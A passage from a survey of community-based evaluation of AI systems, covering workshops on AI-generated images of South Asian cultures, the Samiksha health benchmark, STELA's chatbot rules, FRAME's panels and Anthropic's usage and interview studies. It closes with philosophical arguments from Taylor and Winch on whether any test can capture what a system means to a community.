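In evaluation by community criteria, the people a system portrays or advises decide what counts as a good result, then judge the system by that standard. Most audits instead use a standard written by someone outside the community, such as a law or a model card. Community members have to explain what a picture or an answer should have been like, and they may find that they disagree.

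### The South Asian workshops

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri, Díaz and two other Google researchers studied how 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka judged AI-generated images of their own cultures. Local partners helped them find participants who differed in ways that matter in each country. Muslims, for instance, are a minority in Sri Lanka but not in Pakistan.

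Participants first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and each participant commented individually on whether the results were a good representation of their cultural experience. The researchers deliberately didn't define "good" or "representation". If they had asked participants to rate the variety of skin tones, as some tests do, the researchers would have chosen the standard themselves.

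The participants then met in groups for about four hours, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India. They discussed what they wanted from such images, refined their prompts with an AI model and debated the results. The participants supplied the criteria, but the researchers decided afterwards how to group the comments into five dimensions and what to call each one.

| Dimension | What people checked | Example |
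|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a particular real thing looks right | Participants couldn't get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure |
| Missingness | Whether something they expected is absent | The images of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach |
| Specificity | Whether the details belong to this culture rather than a similar one | Long dresses and hijabs in an image of Pakistan looked more Arab |
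| Coherence | Whether the parts belong together and people behave as they would in life | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | What the image suggests beyond what it shows | Everyone in a set of Pakistani images had a beard |

A fixed answer key works well for the Lotus Tower. There is only one, and photographs show its shape, so an evaluator could spot an inaccurate generated picture without consulting Sri Lankans. A key works less well for the beards, because many Pakistani men have them and each picture may be correct on its own. The participant who complained was objecting to a Western stereotype that the pictures suggested together. An evaluator could compare the share of bearded men in the pictures with a survey of Pakistani men, but would first have to learn that beards, rather than moustaches or caps, evoke the stereotype. Even a matching share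 might not settle the complaint, because the same bearded man could suggest piety to one viewer and danger to another.

An answer key could cover part of the other three dimensions. For example, a list of what Sri Lankans expect to see could include beaches, but few people would think to write "no boats at a gurdwara" before seeing the picture. Qadri and colleagues recommend using thin and thick evaluations together, and acknowledge that researchers still have to test which method suits each dimension.

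### Disagreements, and judgements without reasons

In the Pakistani workshop, a young woman argued that images should show the traditional clothes most women wear in a bazaar, although she described crop tops as "very me". A man of about the same age replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman from a modern society. Another woman said that ambassadors would want flattering pictures of Pakistan, but she wanted the stray cats and electricity poles. A participant from Kashmir said that women in hijabs may add diversity to images elsewhere but are the majority where she lives. For her, a diverse set would include Muslims without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim.

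Participants resolved some differences by sharing facts. A man and a woman from different parts of northern Pakistan both celebrated the holiday of Nauroz, he with egg-breaking contests and she with music and sports, while a participant from Punjab had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. The argument about clothes was over what a picture of Pakistan ought to show, so more facts wouldn't have settled it. Some debates ended without agreement.

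Some participants knew that an image was wrong but struggled to explain why, saying "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". They may have been using knowledge they couldn't state, as native speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule, or they may have disliked something incidental, such as the lighting. An evaluator could check by showing new images to several people separately. If they object to the same images, they are probably responding to something in them, although the response could still come from a shared prejudice. An evaluator who accepts only criteria that people can state will discard these judgements without finding out whether they reflect real knowledge.

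### From a workshop to a checklist

Workshops are slow, and somebody has to hold new ones for each new model. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried to make the criteria reusable. They held workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. From the discussions they wrote yes/no criteria for pictures of six objects, including the guide cane and Kerala's long racing boat. An image passes only if it meets all *k* criteria for its object:

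$$A(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} c_j(x)$$

where $c_j(x)$ is 1 if image *x* meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. When the researchers applied the checklists to 50 new images of each object, 40% of the guide canes passed, compared with 8% of the braille notetakers and none of the racing boats. The checklists also showed which feature was wrong each time. They matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the images from the workshops, but this is a weak test because the researchers had used the same verdicts to write the criteria.

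Participants had disagreed about 33% of those images, and the researchers left out the most contested criteria. One was whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. In Britain, red bands on a white cane signal that its user is deaf as well as blind, so a detail that looks optional to one blind person may be essential to another. The checklist also omits a preference that blind participants shared. They preferred notetakers with braille keyboards, partly because these emphasise tactile culture, but an image passes with either a braille or an ordinary keyboard. An image generator could therefore get full marks even if it always drew ordinary keyboards.

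### Samiksha's health questions

Samiksha tests how well chatbots answer health questions in India. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe a pilot that Microsoft Research India ran in the summer of 2025 with Karya, which provides paid data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project. It had three phases:

1. Researchers interviewed five health organisations about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. From the interviews they drew up eight topics, such as maternal health, and a category for everything else.
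2. Fifteen paid workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, drawing on their own lives and concerns.
3. Twenty-three workers, twelve of whom had also written questions, rated the answers of three language models on four criteria. They also compared answers in pairs and recorded spoken reasons for their choices.

The questions are the pilot's most useful product. One person asked what to do when older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately but hospital doctors prevent it. Another had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Medical benchmarks that use exam questions would rarely include questions like these. The researchers' examples influenced what workers wrote. After seeing an example about a snakebite, workers wrote several questions about rat bites.

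The workers preferred Qwen3's answers overall and liked Llama 3.1's least. When the researchers also tried GPT-4o as a judge, it rated Sarvam-M highest, and its ratings correlated only weakly with the workers' (about 0.13).

The rating form left out much of what the health organisations had asked for. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, to reassure people without prescribing, and to take their families into account. But the pilot tested single replies to single questions, so the researchers reduced this advice to four criteria: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. A developer could have written these without consulting anyone. A chatbot that first asked a worried mother for more details, as the organisations wanted, might even score lower because it had not answered her question.

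The organisations also gave conflicting advice. One favoured reassuring, slightly optimistic answers, and another wanted complete facts with references. Health workers tended to like short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer ones. Hamna and colleagues combined these views in a single rubric, so readers can't tell from a score whom an answer suits. Separate rubrics for health workers and patients would have preserved the difference. The paired comparisons reflected more of the workers' own standards, because the researchers gave the workers no guidelines on what makes an answer better.

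A community's judgement is also the wrong test for some claims, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue. The workers rated accuracy by general impression and found it difficult. Hamna and colleagues recommend a separate rubric for medical experts. According to Microsoft, Samiksha has since grown to more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations, and Karya reports that the questions now cover several subject areas. More questions broaden the test but don't restore any criterion missing from the form.

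### STELA's rules for chatbots

In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) turned community discussions into rules of behaviour. They held eight 90-minute online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, with two groups each for women, Latino participants, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on hateful speech suggested themes, and the researchers used a language model to generate sample conversations. Participants rated how appropriate each conversation was on a seven-point scale, discussed it, and rated it again without seeing one another's ratings. Two researchers then converted the comments into 38 rules.

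In one sample, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that five years in industry meant the user was no longer underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell. Another worried that such an answer could discourage someone from going into higher education. The final rules include one against assuming a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated them. An evaluator can check any conversation against that rule, but the rule doesn't mention the worry about discouraging someone from higher education. Someone who knows only the rule might treat a wrong guess about a user's taste in music as just as serious as a wrong guess about whether the user is underprivileged.

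Bergman and colleagues sorted these rules and three sets written by AI developers into categories. Impartiality accounted for 21.3% of the STELA rules, compared with 4.2% for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and none for Claude or Llama 2. Avoiding harm accounted for 10.6%, compared with 30.5% to 73.3% in the developers' sets. The researchers suggest that developers' rules reflect their own perspectives and their organisations' needs. But the researchers had left out the most toxic samples to protect participants, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against threats or advice on weapons. Whether the community's rules would prevent more harm is still unknown.

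Outside experts checked that the rules matched what people had said. A better check would have been to show each rule to the participants whose comments led to it, since they could say whether it still expressed what they meant.

### Who speaks for a community

The 37 participants in the South Asian workshops were not elected representatives, and Qadri and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to everyone in the region. Thirty were under 35, and 31 had an undergraduate or postgraduate education. An older or less educated group might have cared less about whether Pakistan looked modern.

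People in the same country can also notice different faults. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), an earlier study of image generators, Indian participants from an oppressed caste described disempowering portrayals of Dalits in depth, while others did not. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh stressed how Indian the pictures of South Asia looked, a point the Indian groups made less forcefully.

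Choosing participants at random doesn't solve this problem. If one member of a community in six would recognise a certain insult, the chance that a random workshop of eight includes none of them is

$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^8 \approx 0.23$$

The chance that it includes exactly one is about 0.37, and that person would have to raise the matter alone. An evaluator should recruit extra people from groups likely to bear the harm, and let them meet separately before any mixed discussion. It also helps to ask each participant, "Who would disagree with you?"

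### Recording dissent

For each criterion, the evaluator should record who proposed it, who rejected it and why. The evaluator can then report the results for contested criteria separately. For the guide canes, the evaluator would report how many images showed red tape and give both views on whether they should. Collecting ratings before and after a discussion, as in STELA, can show who changed their mind. Keeping the second rating private makes it less likely that someone changes a rating merely to go along with the group.

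Some disagreements are easier to handle when people judge images as a set rather than one at a time. The young man who asked for one modern woman in four pictures was not asking to remove traditional dress from the other three. His criterion can't be tested on single images, because any one of the four could be acceptable on its own.

### Keeping up with a changing culture

An Indian participant with ties to Punjab said that her mother and grandmother covered their heads, but that she no longer saw women do so, even in villages. A Pakistani participant thought some images looked like the 1970s. A checklist can also become outdated, and it could even slow such changes if developers train image generators to satisfy it.

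Evaluators should therefore record the date and place of every set of criteria and decide in advance when to review it. They can begin the review with the contested criteria, since disagreement may mean that a custom is changing. The review should include both new participants and some of the original ones. One woman's account of Punjabi villages may not be representative, and women elsewhere may still cover their heads, so a revised criterion should allow for the range of current practice.

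### What participants are owed

Pay varies widely, even within one study. Johnson and colleagues paid participants in the UK £75 and those in India 500 rupees (about £5) for one-hour workshops. Lower prices in India probably explain only part of the gap. STELA's participants received $75 an hour. Samiksha's workers earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each evaluation task. The health organisations received nothing, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay such organisations in future. Paying for each question rewards speed, but the value of the test depends on thoughtful questions.

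Participants should also know what will happen to their criteria. Johnson and colleagues warn that taking part may not lead to better images in the products people use. Before people agree to take part, an organiser can tell them whether any developer has promised to act on the results, who will own the checklist and when they will hear what happened to it.

### When a community's norm harms some of its members

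The health organisations in Samiksha wanted chatbots to consider a person's family instead of treating everyone as an isolated individual. In one of the project's example questions, a patient can't speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything. If mothers in her community expect to be told, an answer that respects that custom could harm her.

Bergman and colleagues had experts check STELA's rules against the law and human rights, and found some tensions. They conclude that deferring to experts may sometimes be needed as a corrective, even though it is less participatory. They published the rules without the experts' changes, so readers can see what participants asked for.

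Deferring to experts carries a risk too, because a developer could dismiss any inconvenient criterion as a threat to somebody's rights. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing a short list of limits before the workshops, such as patients' right to confidentiality. Walzer's thin morality is a reasonable guide for choosing them, so the list should contain limits that people almost anywhere would recognise, not the evaluator's whole outlook. If participants propose a criterion that crosses a limit, the evaluator should report it with the objection but not score the system by it. The evaluator should also speak privately to the people a criterion would harm, since a daughter may stay silent in front of her mother without agreeing.

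### Judging images and living with a system

Workshop participants know they are there to judge, and may study a picture for longer than they would in daily life. A teacher in Lahore who uses an image generator for worksheets might crop the pictures, give up on the tool or stop noticing the beards in them after a month. Her pupils might laugh at the pictures or take them as normal. A workshop can't show which of these will happen. Rating a chatbot's answer about a sick child is also different from deciding at night whether to take the child to hospital.

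The workshops are better evidence of what people value when they have time to think and debate with others. An ethnographer could take the worksh​op criteria to the teacher's school to find out which ones matter in use, and whether people there apply standards that nobody mentioned in the workshop.

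## Scaling up with panels, AI interviewers and language models

Close observation is slow and covers few places. The Berkeley study took eight months at one company. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and developers keep replacing the models behind them.

Researchers have tried to study more people by using large panels, automated analysis of conversation logs, AI interviewers, and language models that interpret what people do. All of these methods risk losing what an ethnographer gets by being there, such as the real setting, the categories people themselves use, and the chance to be surprised.

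### FRAME's panels

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University, plans to have thousands of people try commercial AI systems under comparable conditions. Its white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, builds on what co-author Gabriella Waters calls "user entropy", the variation in how people word requests, how they interpret the same answer, and why they adapt or abandon a tool. FRAME wants to measure this variation, which benchmark designers usually treat as noise.

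In information theory, entropy has an exact definition. If a share $p_k$ of people behave in way *k*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The white paper doesn't give a formula, and entropy would not be enough on its own. Suppose half a panel sends an AI-drafted letter unchanged, a quarter rewrite it and a quarter give up. The entropy is 1.5 bits, and it would be the same if half gave up, a quarter rewrote the letter and a quarter sent it unchanged, although the tool would be much less useful. FRAME therefore plans to report how often each kind of behaviour occurs, such as reliance, workarounds and abandonment.

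The trials would take place in a "testing sandbox", where remote participants would work through realistic tasks and report how they phrased their requests, what confused them and when they gave up. Software would log whether they overrode the AI or went back to their old way of working. Scripted chatbot sessions would run the same tasks without people. Human scorers and a language model would label both sets of sessions using the same rubrics. Comparing the scripted and human sessions would show how much people's behaviour matters, and comparing the two sets of labels would show what the language model overlooks or adds. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into six families of indicators, ranging from rework to long-term cultural change, for people deciding whether to deploy a system.

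The white paper, published in March 2026, reports no trial results and leaves the exact formulas for later. Its main weakness is that participants would do set tasks in an artificial environment, much as in ARIA, although it describes the approach as "in situ". To avoid handling confidential data, FRAME would recreate a workplace and recruit people such as qualified nurses instead of entering a hospital. A nurse in the sandbox could show that a sepsis warning is hard to read, but she wouldn't have to phone a sceptical doctor and work with him again the next day. The designers could add a simulated doctor, but only if they already knew that the phone call was difficult.

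The plan does more to preserve people's own categories, because participants act as reporters rather than raters and FRAME intends to base its rubrics on what it observes. If evaluators keep the written accounts alongside the scores, they can check whether two people who "abandoned" a tool did so for the same reason. Organisations would sponsor trials of systems they care about. The university's policies would govern the methods, analysis and publication, but they wouldn't help a community whose questions no sponsor wants to fund.

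### Conversation logs and Clio

Logs record what people typed for their own purposes, so researchers don't have to invent tasks. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic described it as a "bottom-up" method, in contrast to tests that require knowing in advance what to look for. In more recent publications, the company calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

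Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on.
2. Claude answers the questions for each conversation in a sample.
3. Software groups similar answers to the open-ended questions into clusters and counts the answers to the others.
4. Claude writes a name and description for each cluster. Clusters with too few people or conversations are dropped or merged with others.

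Researchers outside AI companies have complained that they can't check what these companies publish about how people use their products. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations.

A pilot that began in February 2026 partly answers this complaint. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions, and each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and it released the aggregate data. But Anthropic drew the samples, paid for the analysis and had the final say on what to share. It edited or removed clusters covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. It also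 withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected a badly worded prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

Protecting privacy also makes small communities harder to see. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The company now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. If the minimum were 100 conversations, for example, a practice would have to appear in at least 0.04% of a 250,000-conversation sample to be reported separately, so a custom confined to a few villages would probably be left out.

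Open-ended questions can reveal unexpected uses, but Claude may also invent an answer when a conversation contains no evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit. Claude also tends to find problems when asked for them. It may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy". These labels are thick concepts in Williams's sense, because they both describe and condemn. Someone who reads only the labels can't tell whether the users would share Claude's judgement.

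Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable" and advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is. In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly match their cluster's description, but that check covered only conversation topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

The data also lack information about the setting, except for what users mention. The pilot excluded business accounts, so it shows little about AI tools that employers provide. As with Weerwi's logs, two people can leave the same record for different reasons.

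### Interviews conducted by Claude

Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer to find out what people do with Claude's answers after a chat and how they feel about AI. Researchers set the goals, and Claude drafts an interview plan for them to edit. Claude then interviews each person in writing, adapts its follow-up questions and helps analyse the transcripts. In the first test, the researchers included their hypotheses about each group in Claude's instructions, which may have steered Claude towards what they expected.

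The test involved 10- to 15-minute interviews with 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworker platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Sixty-five percent of participants said AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. The difference could arise because the two groups contained different people, or because people edit Claude's output after the chat or misjudge their own habits. Observing people at work could help distinguish these explanations.

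The interviews did reveal things people hide from colleagues. One fact-checker kept quiet about using AI because so many people dislike it, saying, "I don't tell anyone my process". All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated that 60% of the ideas came from AI. Written interviews also have limits. A microbiologist said that work with one strain of bacteria depended on differences in colour that "have to be seen to be understood", so Claude could learn that the skill existed but not what the colours looked like.

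Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports a much larger study. For one week in December 2025, the company invited Claude.ai users to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, using 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* finds the claim plausible, comparing the study with an archive of up to 59,000 testimonies about genocide. The interviews add up to between 13,000 and 20,000 hours, but each lasted only about 10 to 15 minutes, so their number is a poor measure of depth.

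Claude asked people what they would want from AI if they had a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards it, and what worried them. Many people first mentioned productivity, but when Claude followed up by asking what that would make possible, they talked about their lives outside work. A worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had given them time to cook with their mother.

Claude then assigned each person's hopes to one main category. It put 18.8% of people in "professional excellence" and 11.1% in "time freedom", but the Colombian worker's answer could fit either. The ranking therefore depends partly on how Claude separates wanting to work better from wanting more free time. Translation can also hide people's own categories. A Ukrainian soldier credited "my AI friends" with bringing him back to life, but the English quotation doesn't show which word for friend he used,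 or how close a friendship it implies.

The sample probably makes the results more favourable to AI. 81% of participants said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted, but all participants already had a Claude account and had agreed to be interviewed by Claude. The newsletter Savvy Monk notes that nearly half came from North America and Western Europe, and that Claude asked about hopes before concerns. In separate research, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who distrust these companies are probably less likely to volunteer for an interview run by one.

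Anthropic also has an interest in the results, which it uses to help shape Claude. Claude conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and picked out quotations for staff to review. The company did publish unflattering quotations, including one from someone who lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead. It also released the transcripts of the 1,250 earlier interviews, so others can categorise them differently. But if Claude failed to follow up a hint during an interview, reanalysing the transcript can't recover what the participant would have said.

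A useful test would be to have Claude interview people an ethnographer has already observed for months. At the company in the Berkeley study, employees might not mention the prompts they sent at lunch when Claude asked about breaks, because they rarely thought of sending them as work.

### Language models as interpreters

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose having language models write thick descriptions. They argue that large institutions rely on numbers because, until recently, only people could write and compare detailed interpretations. A music service, for example, records which songs someone skipped, but not whether they were working or entertaining friends. In the approach they consider most promising, a language model would identify the themes that matter in a setting, define them and score how strongly each one appears. Professional researchers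 would check some of the results.

Kommers and colleagues propose this system but report no test of it. The scoring step also turns the description back into a number. They recognise that such a system could apply one culture's standards everywhere while appearing to respect context. They also worry that, if it worked, a government could use it to search people's posts for forbidden opinions. They want models to preserve conflicting interpretations and to combine insiders' understanding of a culture with outsiders' distance from it.

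The model would also need the right context. In the invented housing office, a log would record that R. replaced an apology, but not the joke that explained why. An ethnographer could include the joke in notes given to the model, which might then help compare hundreds of similar notes. But the ethnographer would already have done much of the work of thick description.

The evidence on whether language models reproduce a community's interpretations is mixed and mostly indirect. Kommers and colleagues cite research in which models could distinguish ordinary uses of a phrase from "dog whistles", which carry a hidden message for a particular audience. But in the 2025 Samiksha pilot, GPT-4o's ratings of health answers correlated only weakly with those of Indian workers. Anthropic also warned in 2026 that Claude's cluster labels can make ordinary behaviour sound alarming. Models may do better with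 well-known political codes, which people have often explained in writing, than with a joke known only in one office. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o.

Common ways of scoring models can reward them for flattening differences. Suppose 60% of a community consider a joke affectionate and 40% consider it insulting. A model that always answers "affectionate" agrees with a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that gives both answers in the same proportions as the community agrees only

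$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

or 52% of the time. The model that ignores the minority gets the better score, so an evaluator should also check whether a model reproduces the range of interpretations.

### Using a model's mistakes to direct fieldwork

In an earlier experiment, *The Thick Machine*, Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022) gave a neural network a more modest role. They collected 175,000 comments from public Danish Facebook pages. Each commenter had also reacted to the original post with one of five emojis: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry". The researchers trained the network to predict the emoji from the words in the comment, ignoring word order. They included equal numbers of each reaction, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

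The network was right 51% of the time. Members of the researchers' lab played the same game on a homemade arcade machine, which hid the commenters' names, pictures and the surrounding discussion to put the players in the same position as the network. They were right 52% of the time, but they made only 188 guesses, so their true accuracy could plausibly be between about 45% and 59%.

The players guessed "love" too often, and only 37% of those guesses were correct. On the real pages, "love" was 7 to 14 times as common as the other reactions, so the players may have been relying on experience of Facebook that misled them in the game's balanced sample. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network and the players interpreted comments in the same way.

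Munk and colleagues then used the network's mistakes to find situations that needed interpretation. The network correctly predicted anger when someone asked how much of a charity donation would go on managers' salaries. When someone wrote that running through autumn leaves made "the most fabulous sound", it predicted "love", but the person had chosen "haha". They suggest that the commenter may have felt childish about enjoying it, and leave it to an ethnographer to learn enough about the person to check.

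The method can help an evaluator notice something unexpected, but not every mistake reveals a deeper meaning. The network ignored word order, and the researchers acknowledge that software designed to detect satire might have got some of the difficult cases right. They illustrated their argument with five correct predictions and five mistakes, chosen at random. A stronger test would mix many more of both and ask people who don't know which is which to judge how ambiguous each comment is. The evaluator would also need to narrow down the mistakes, since an error rate of 49% on the 35,000 test comments gives about 17,000 of them. Correct predictions are worth examining too, because a network can predict a reaction without anyone understanding what the reaction means.

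An evaluator could try the same approach in the housing office by having a language model predict which sentences staff will delete from AI-drafted letters. The model would probably predict that R. will keep a polite apology. If she deletes it from letter after letter, the evaluator should sit with her and ask why.

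## Whether any of these methods can test fit with community meanings

A short argument suggests that no test could show whether a system fits a community's meanings.

1. The same recorded behaviour can carry different meanings in different communities.
2. A test scores recorded behaviour.
3. A test therefore gives the same score to communities that understand a system differently, so it can't settle what the system means to either of them.

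Geertz's wink and twitch illustrate the first step for a single act. An invented example extends it to whole communities. Upper and Lower are villages, each with 40 households that share an irrigation channel, and both adopt the same AI scheduling app. Every week the app offers each household a turn at the water, and the household taps "accept" or "propose a swap". After 20 weeks the two villages' logs match. In each village, households accepted 760 of 800 turns and proposed swaps for the other 40. The app arranged every swap, nobody complained, and the average satisfaction rating was four out of five.

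People in Upper have always traded turns, and they see the app as a quicker way to do it. In Lower, households used to meet and talk until nobody objected to the week's turns. Anyone there who openly asks for a swap is taking sides against a neighbour, so most people accept whatever the app offers. They see the schedule as an order from the head of the irrigation committee, who chose the app. They gave it four out of five to avoid embarrassing him.

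Let $r_U$ and $r_L$ be the two logs, and *T* any rule that turns a log into a verdict. Then

$$r_U = r_L \implies T(r_U) = T(r_L)$$

If the app fits Upper but not Lower, every such rule gives the wrong answer for one of them. A more complex rule won't help, because the logs contain no evidence of this difference.

### How far the argument reaches

The first step is true of any fixed record, but it's easy to read too much into it. For every record, there may be two communities that nobody could tell apart using that record alone, but it doesn't follow that any two communities would match on every possible record. An evaluator who also counted meetings would notice that Lower's had stopped. A critic could then imagine another pair of villages with the same number of meetings, but each new pair needs a more elaborate coincidence. Eventually the villages would have to match in everything people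 do and say, including their jokes, their quarrels and what they tell their children about water. If culture is public, as Geertz thought, villages that matched this completely would not differ in meaning.

The practical difficulty remains, because an evaluator has to know that the meetings matter before deciding to count them.

The second step describes benchmarks and usage logs well, but it is less convincing when Lower's households say what a good schedule would be and then judge the app themselves. These judges already know what a swap means in Lower, so they don't have to work out its meaning from taps on a screen alone. Their words are still recorded behaviour, and a critic can ask what they meant. Politeness towards the committee head may also distort their verdict.

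The word "settle" in the third step is ambiguous. If it means ruling out every rival interpretation, no test can settle meaning, just as no court can settle what a defendant intended. Evaluators usually have a more modest aim, such as certifying that a system fits, testing a claim of fit in a way that could refute it, or comparing two designs.

### Meaning as a construct that needs better indicators

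Supporters of measurement conclude from the two logs only that somebody chose a poor indicator. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that social scientists have measured abstract and disputed concepts such as ideology and democracy for over fifty years. Nobody can observe those concepts directly either, and measurement modelling lets other people dispute how an evaluator has defined them.

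Their main example is text that demeans social groups. They define it through linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and add up the occurrences:

$$D(x) = \sum_k n_k(x)$$

where $n_k(x)$ is the number of times pattern *k* appears in output *x*. Members of the groups can criticise the list of patterns without knowing how the software works. Disabled people might say, for instance, that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". A program that looked for hostile words would miss this, since the word is ordinarily a compliment. Once somebody who knows its other meaning has spoken up, evaluators can count it.

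Wallach and colleagues also describe two widely used stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, that relied on crowdworkers without giving them an explicit definition of a stereotype. The workers had only a general description, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted, and they may have reached contradictory answers.

In Lower, an evaluator could define fit to include a household's ability to object to a turn without taking sides against a neighbour. The indicators might be whether households know how to object, who has objected and what happened next. These indicators would distinguish the two villages, which the satisfaction rating did not.

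But the count has the original problem on a smaller scale, because it would treat "inspirational" the same way in a patronising advert and in a disabled woman's tribute to a disabled friend. Wallach and colleagues also recognise that a developer who suppresses demeaning text may block advice to people writing about their own lives. An evaluator can add an indicator for who is speaking, and later another for irony. Wallach and colleagues don't expect this process to produce certainty, and they say there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. Their approach makes interpretations explicit and easier to correct, but someone still has to notice what the instrument missed.

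### Readings that only other readings can check

The philosopher Charles Taylor (1971), in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, argued that better indicators would not solve this problem. A science built on "brute data", his term for data that nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation, could settle disputes by pointing to the data. The study of meaning has no such foundation. If someone rejects an interpretation of one remark, the interpreter can only appeal to interpretations of other remarks and of the whole situation, which the critic may also reject. Philosophers call this the hermeneutical circle.

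Taylor granted that observers can record some social acts without much dispute, such as raising a hand to vote. But a raised hand is a vote only in a society that distinguishes, among other things, a free choice from a forced one. He made the same point about negotiation, which assumes separate parties who are free to make a deal or walk away. Drawing on a historian's account, he described the traditional Japanese village as one where decisions depended on unanimity. Two parties openly pursuing opposed aims would have broken the consensus, so the villagers did not practice negotiation, even under another name.

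The "Propose a swap" button is for negotiating. On Taylor's account, Upper and Lower perform different acts, rather than holding different opinions about the same act. Asking each household in Lower how it feels about swaps and averaging the answers would treat this difference as a set of private attitudes. Taylor called the relevant meanings "intersubjective" because they belong to the practice itself, and people need them before they can form opinions about it.

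The British philosopher Peter Winch had made a similar argument in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). An observer needs a criterion of sameness to say that two people did the same thing, and Winch thought it had to come from the activity under study. His example was the Pharisee and the tax collector in the Gospel of Luke, one thanking God that he is better than other men and the other begging for mercy. Whether both are praying is a religious question, and a sociologist can't answer it by observing that both men are standing in the temple and talking. He also did not think statistics could correct a misinterpretation, since someone who knew how probable each Chinese word was would still not understand Chinese.

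In a later essay, Winch applied this idea to belief in witchcraft. As Lagerspetz and Ahlskog explain in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, he argued that such beliefs are not a primitive substitute for science and that an outsider has to start from how the believers understand themselves. An evaluator who compared an oracle with a forecasting model only on accuracy might therefore be judging the oracle on something its users don't consult it for.

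Taylor acknowledged that when two interpreters disagree, more evidence may not help, and one may have to tell the other to develop better intuitions or even to change as a person. He thought the better position is the one from which a person can understand both sides, but admitted that this argument persuades only people who already hold that position. This is a serious weakness in an evaluation, because the committee head in Lower and the ethnographer could each accuse the other of lacking insight into village life.

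Taylor also thought exact prediction was impossible in the human sciences, partly because people come to understand themselves in terms that nobody has yet. But an interpretation can still imply what people will tend to do. If a swap is an affront in Lower, people who propose one should tend to apologise, and parents should warn their children against it. The ethnographer has to interpret the apologies and warnings too, but she could be wrong about one without being wrong about the other, so each can check the other. Taylor was right that interpretations can only be checked against other interpretations, but some can still be better supported than others.

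Winch's view also leaves more room for measurement than it may seem to. He allowed researchers to use technical concepts that participants don't use, as long as these are logically tied to concepts that participants do use. His example was "liquidity preference", an economics term that makes sense only because business people have ideas about money, cost and risk. By the same rule, an evaluator can use "over-reliance" if it connects to something teachers or nurses would recognise as relying too much. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit accepts one set of Winch's claims but finds that none of his claims about understanding whole societies is well established.

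Some of Winch's defenders argue that there is no such thing as a social science. Hammersley points out in *Is there any such thing as social science evidence?* that there could then be no social science evidence to inform a practical decision. Evaluators can accept that participants' criteria determine what an act is without rejecting social science, because they still have to investigate what those criteria are and can get them wrong.

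### Norms that appear when someone breaks them

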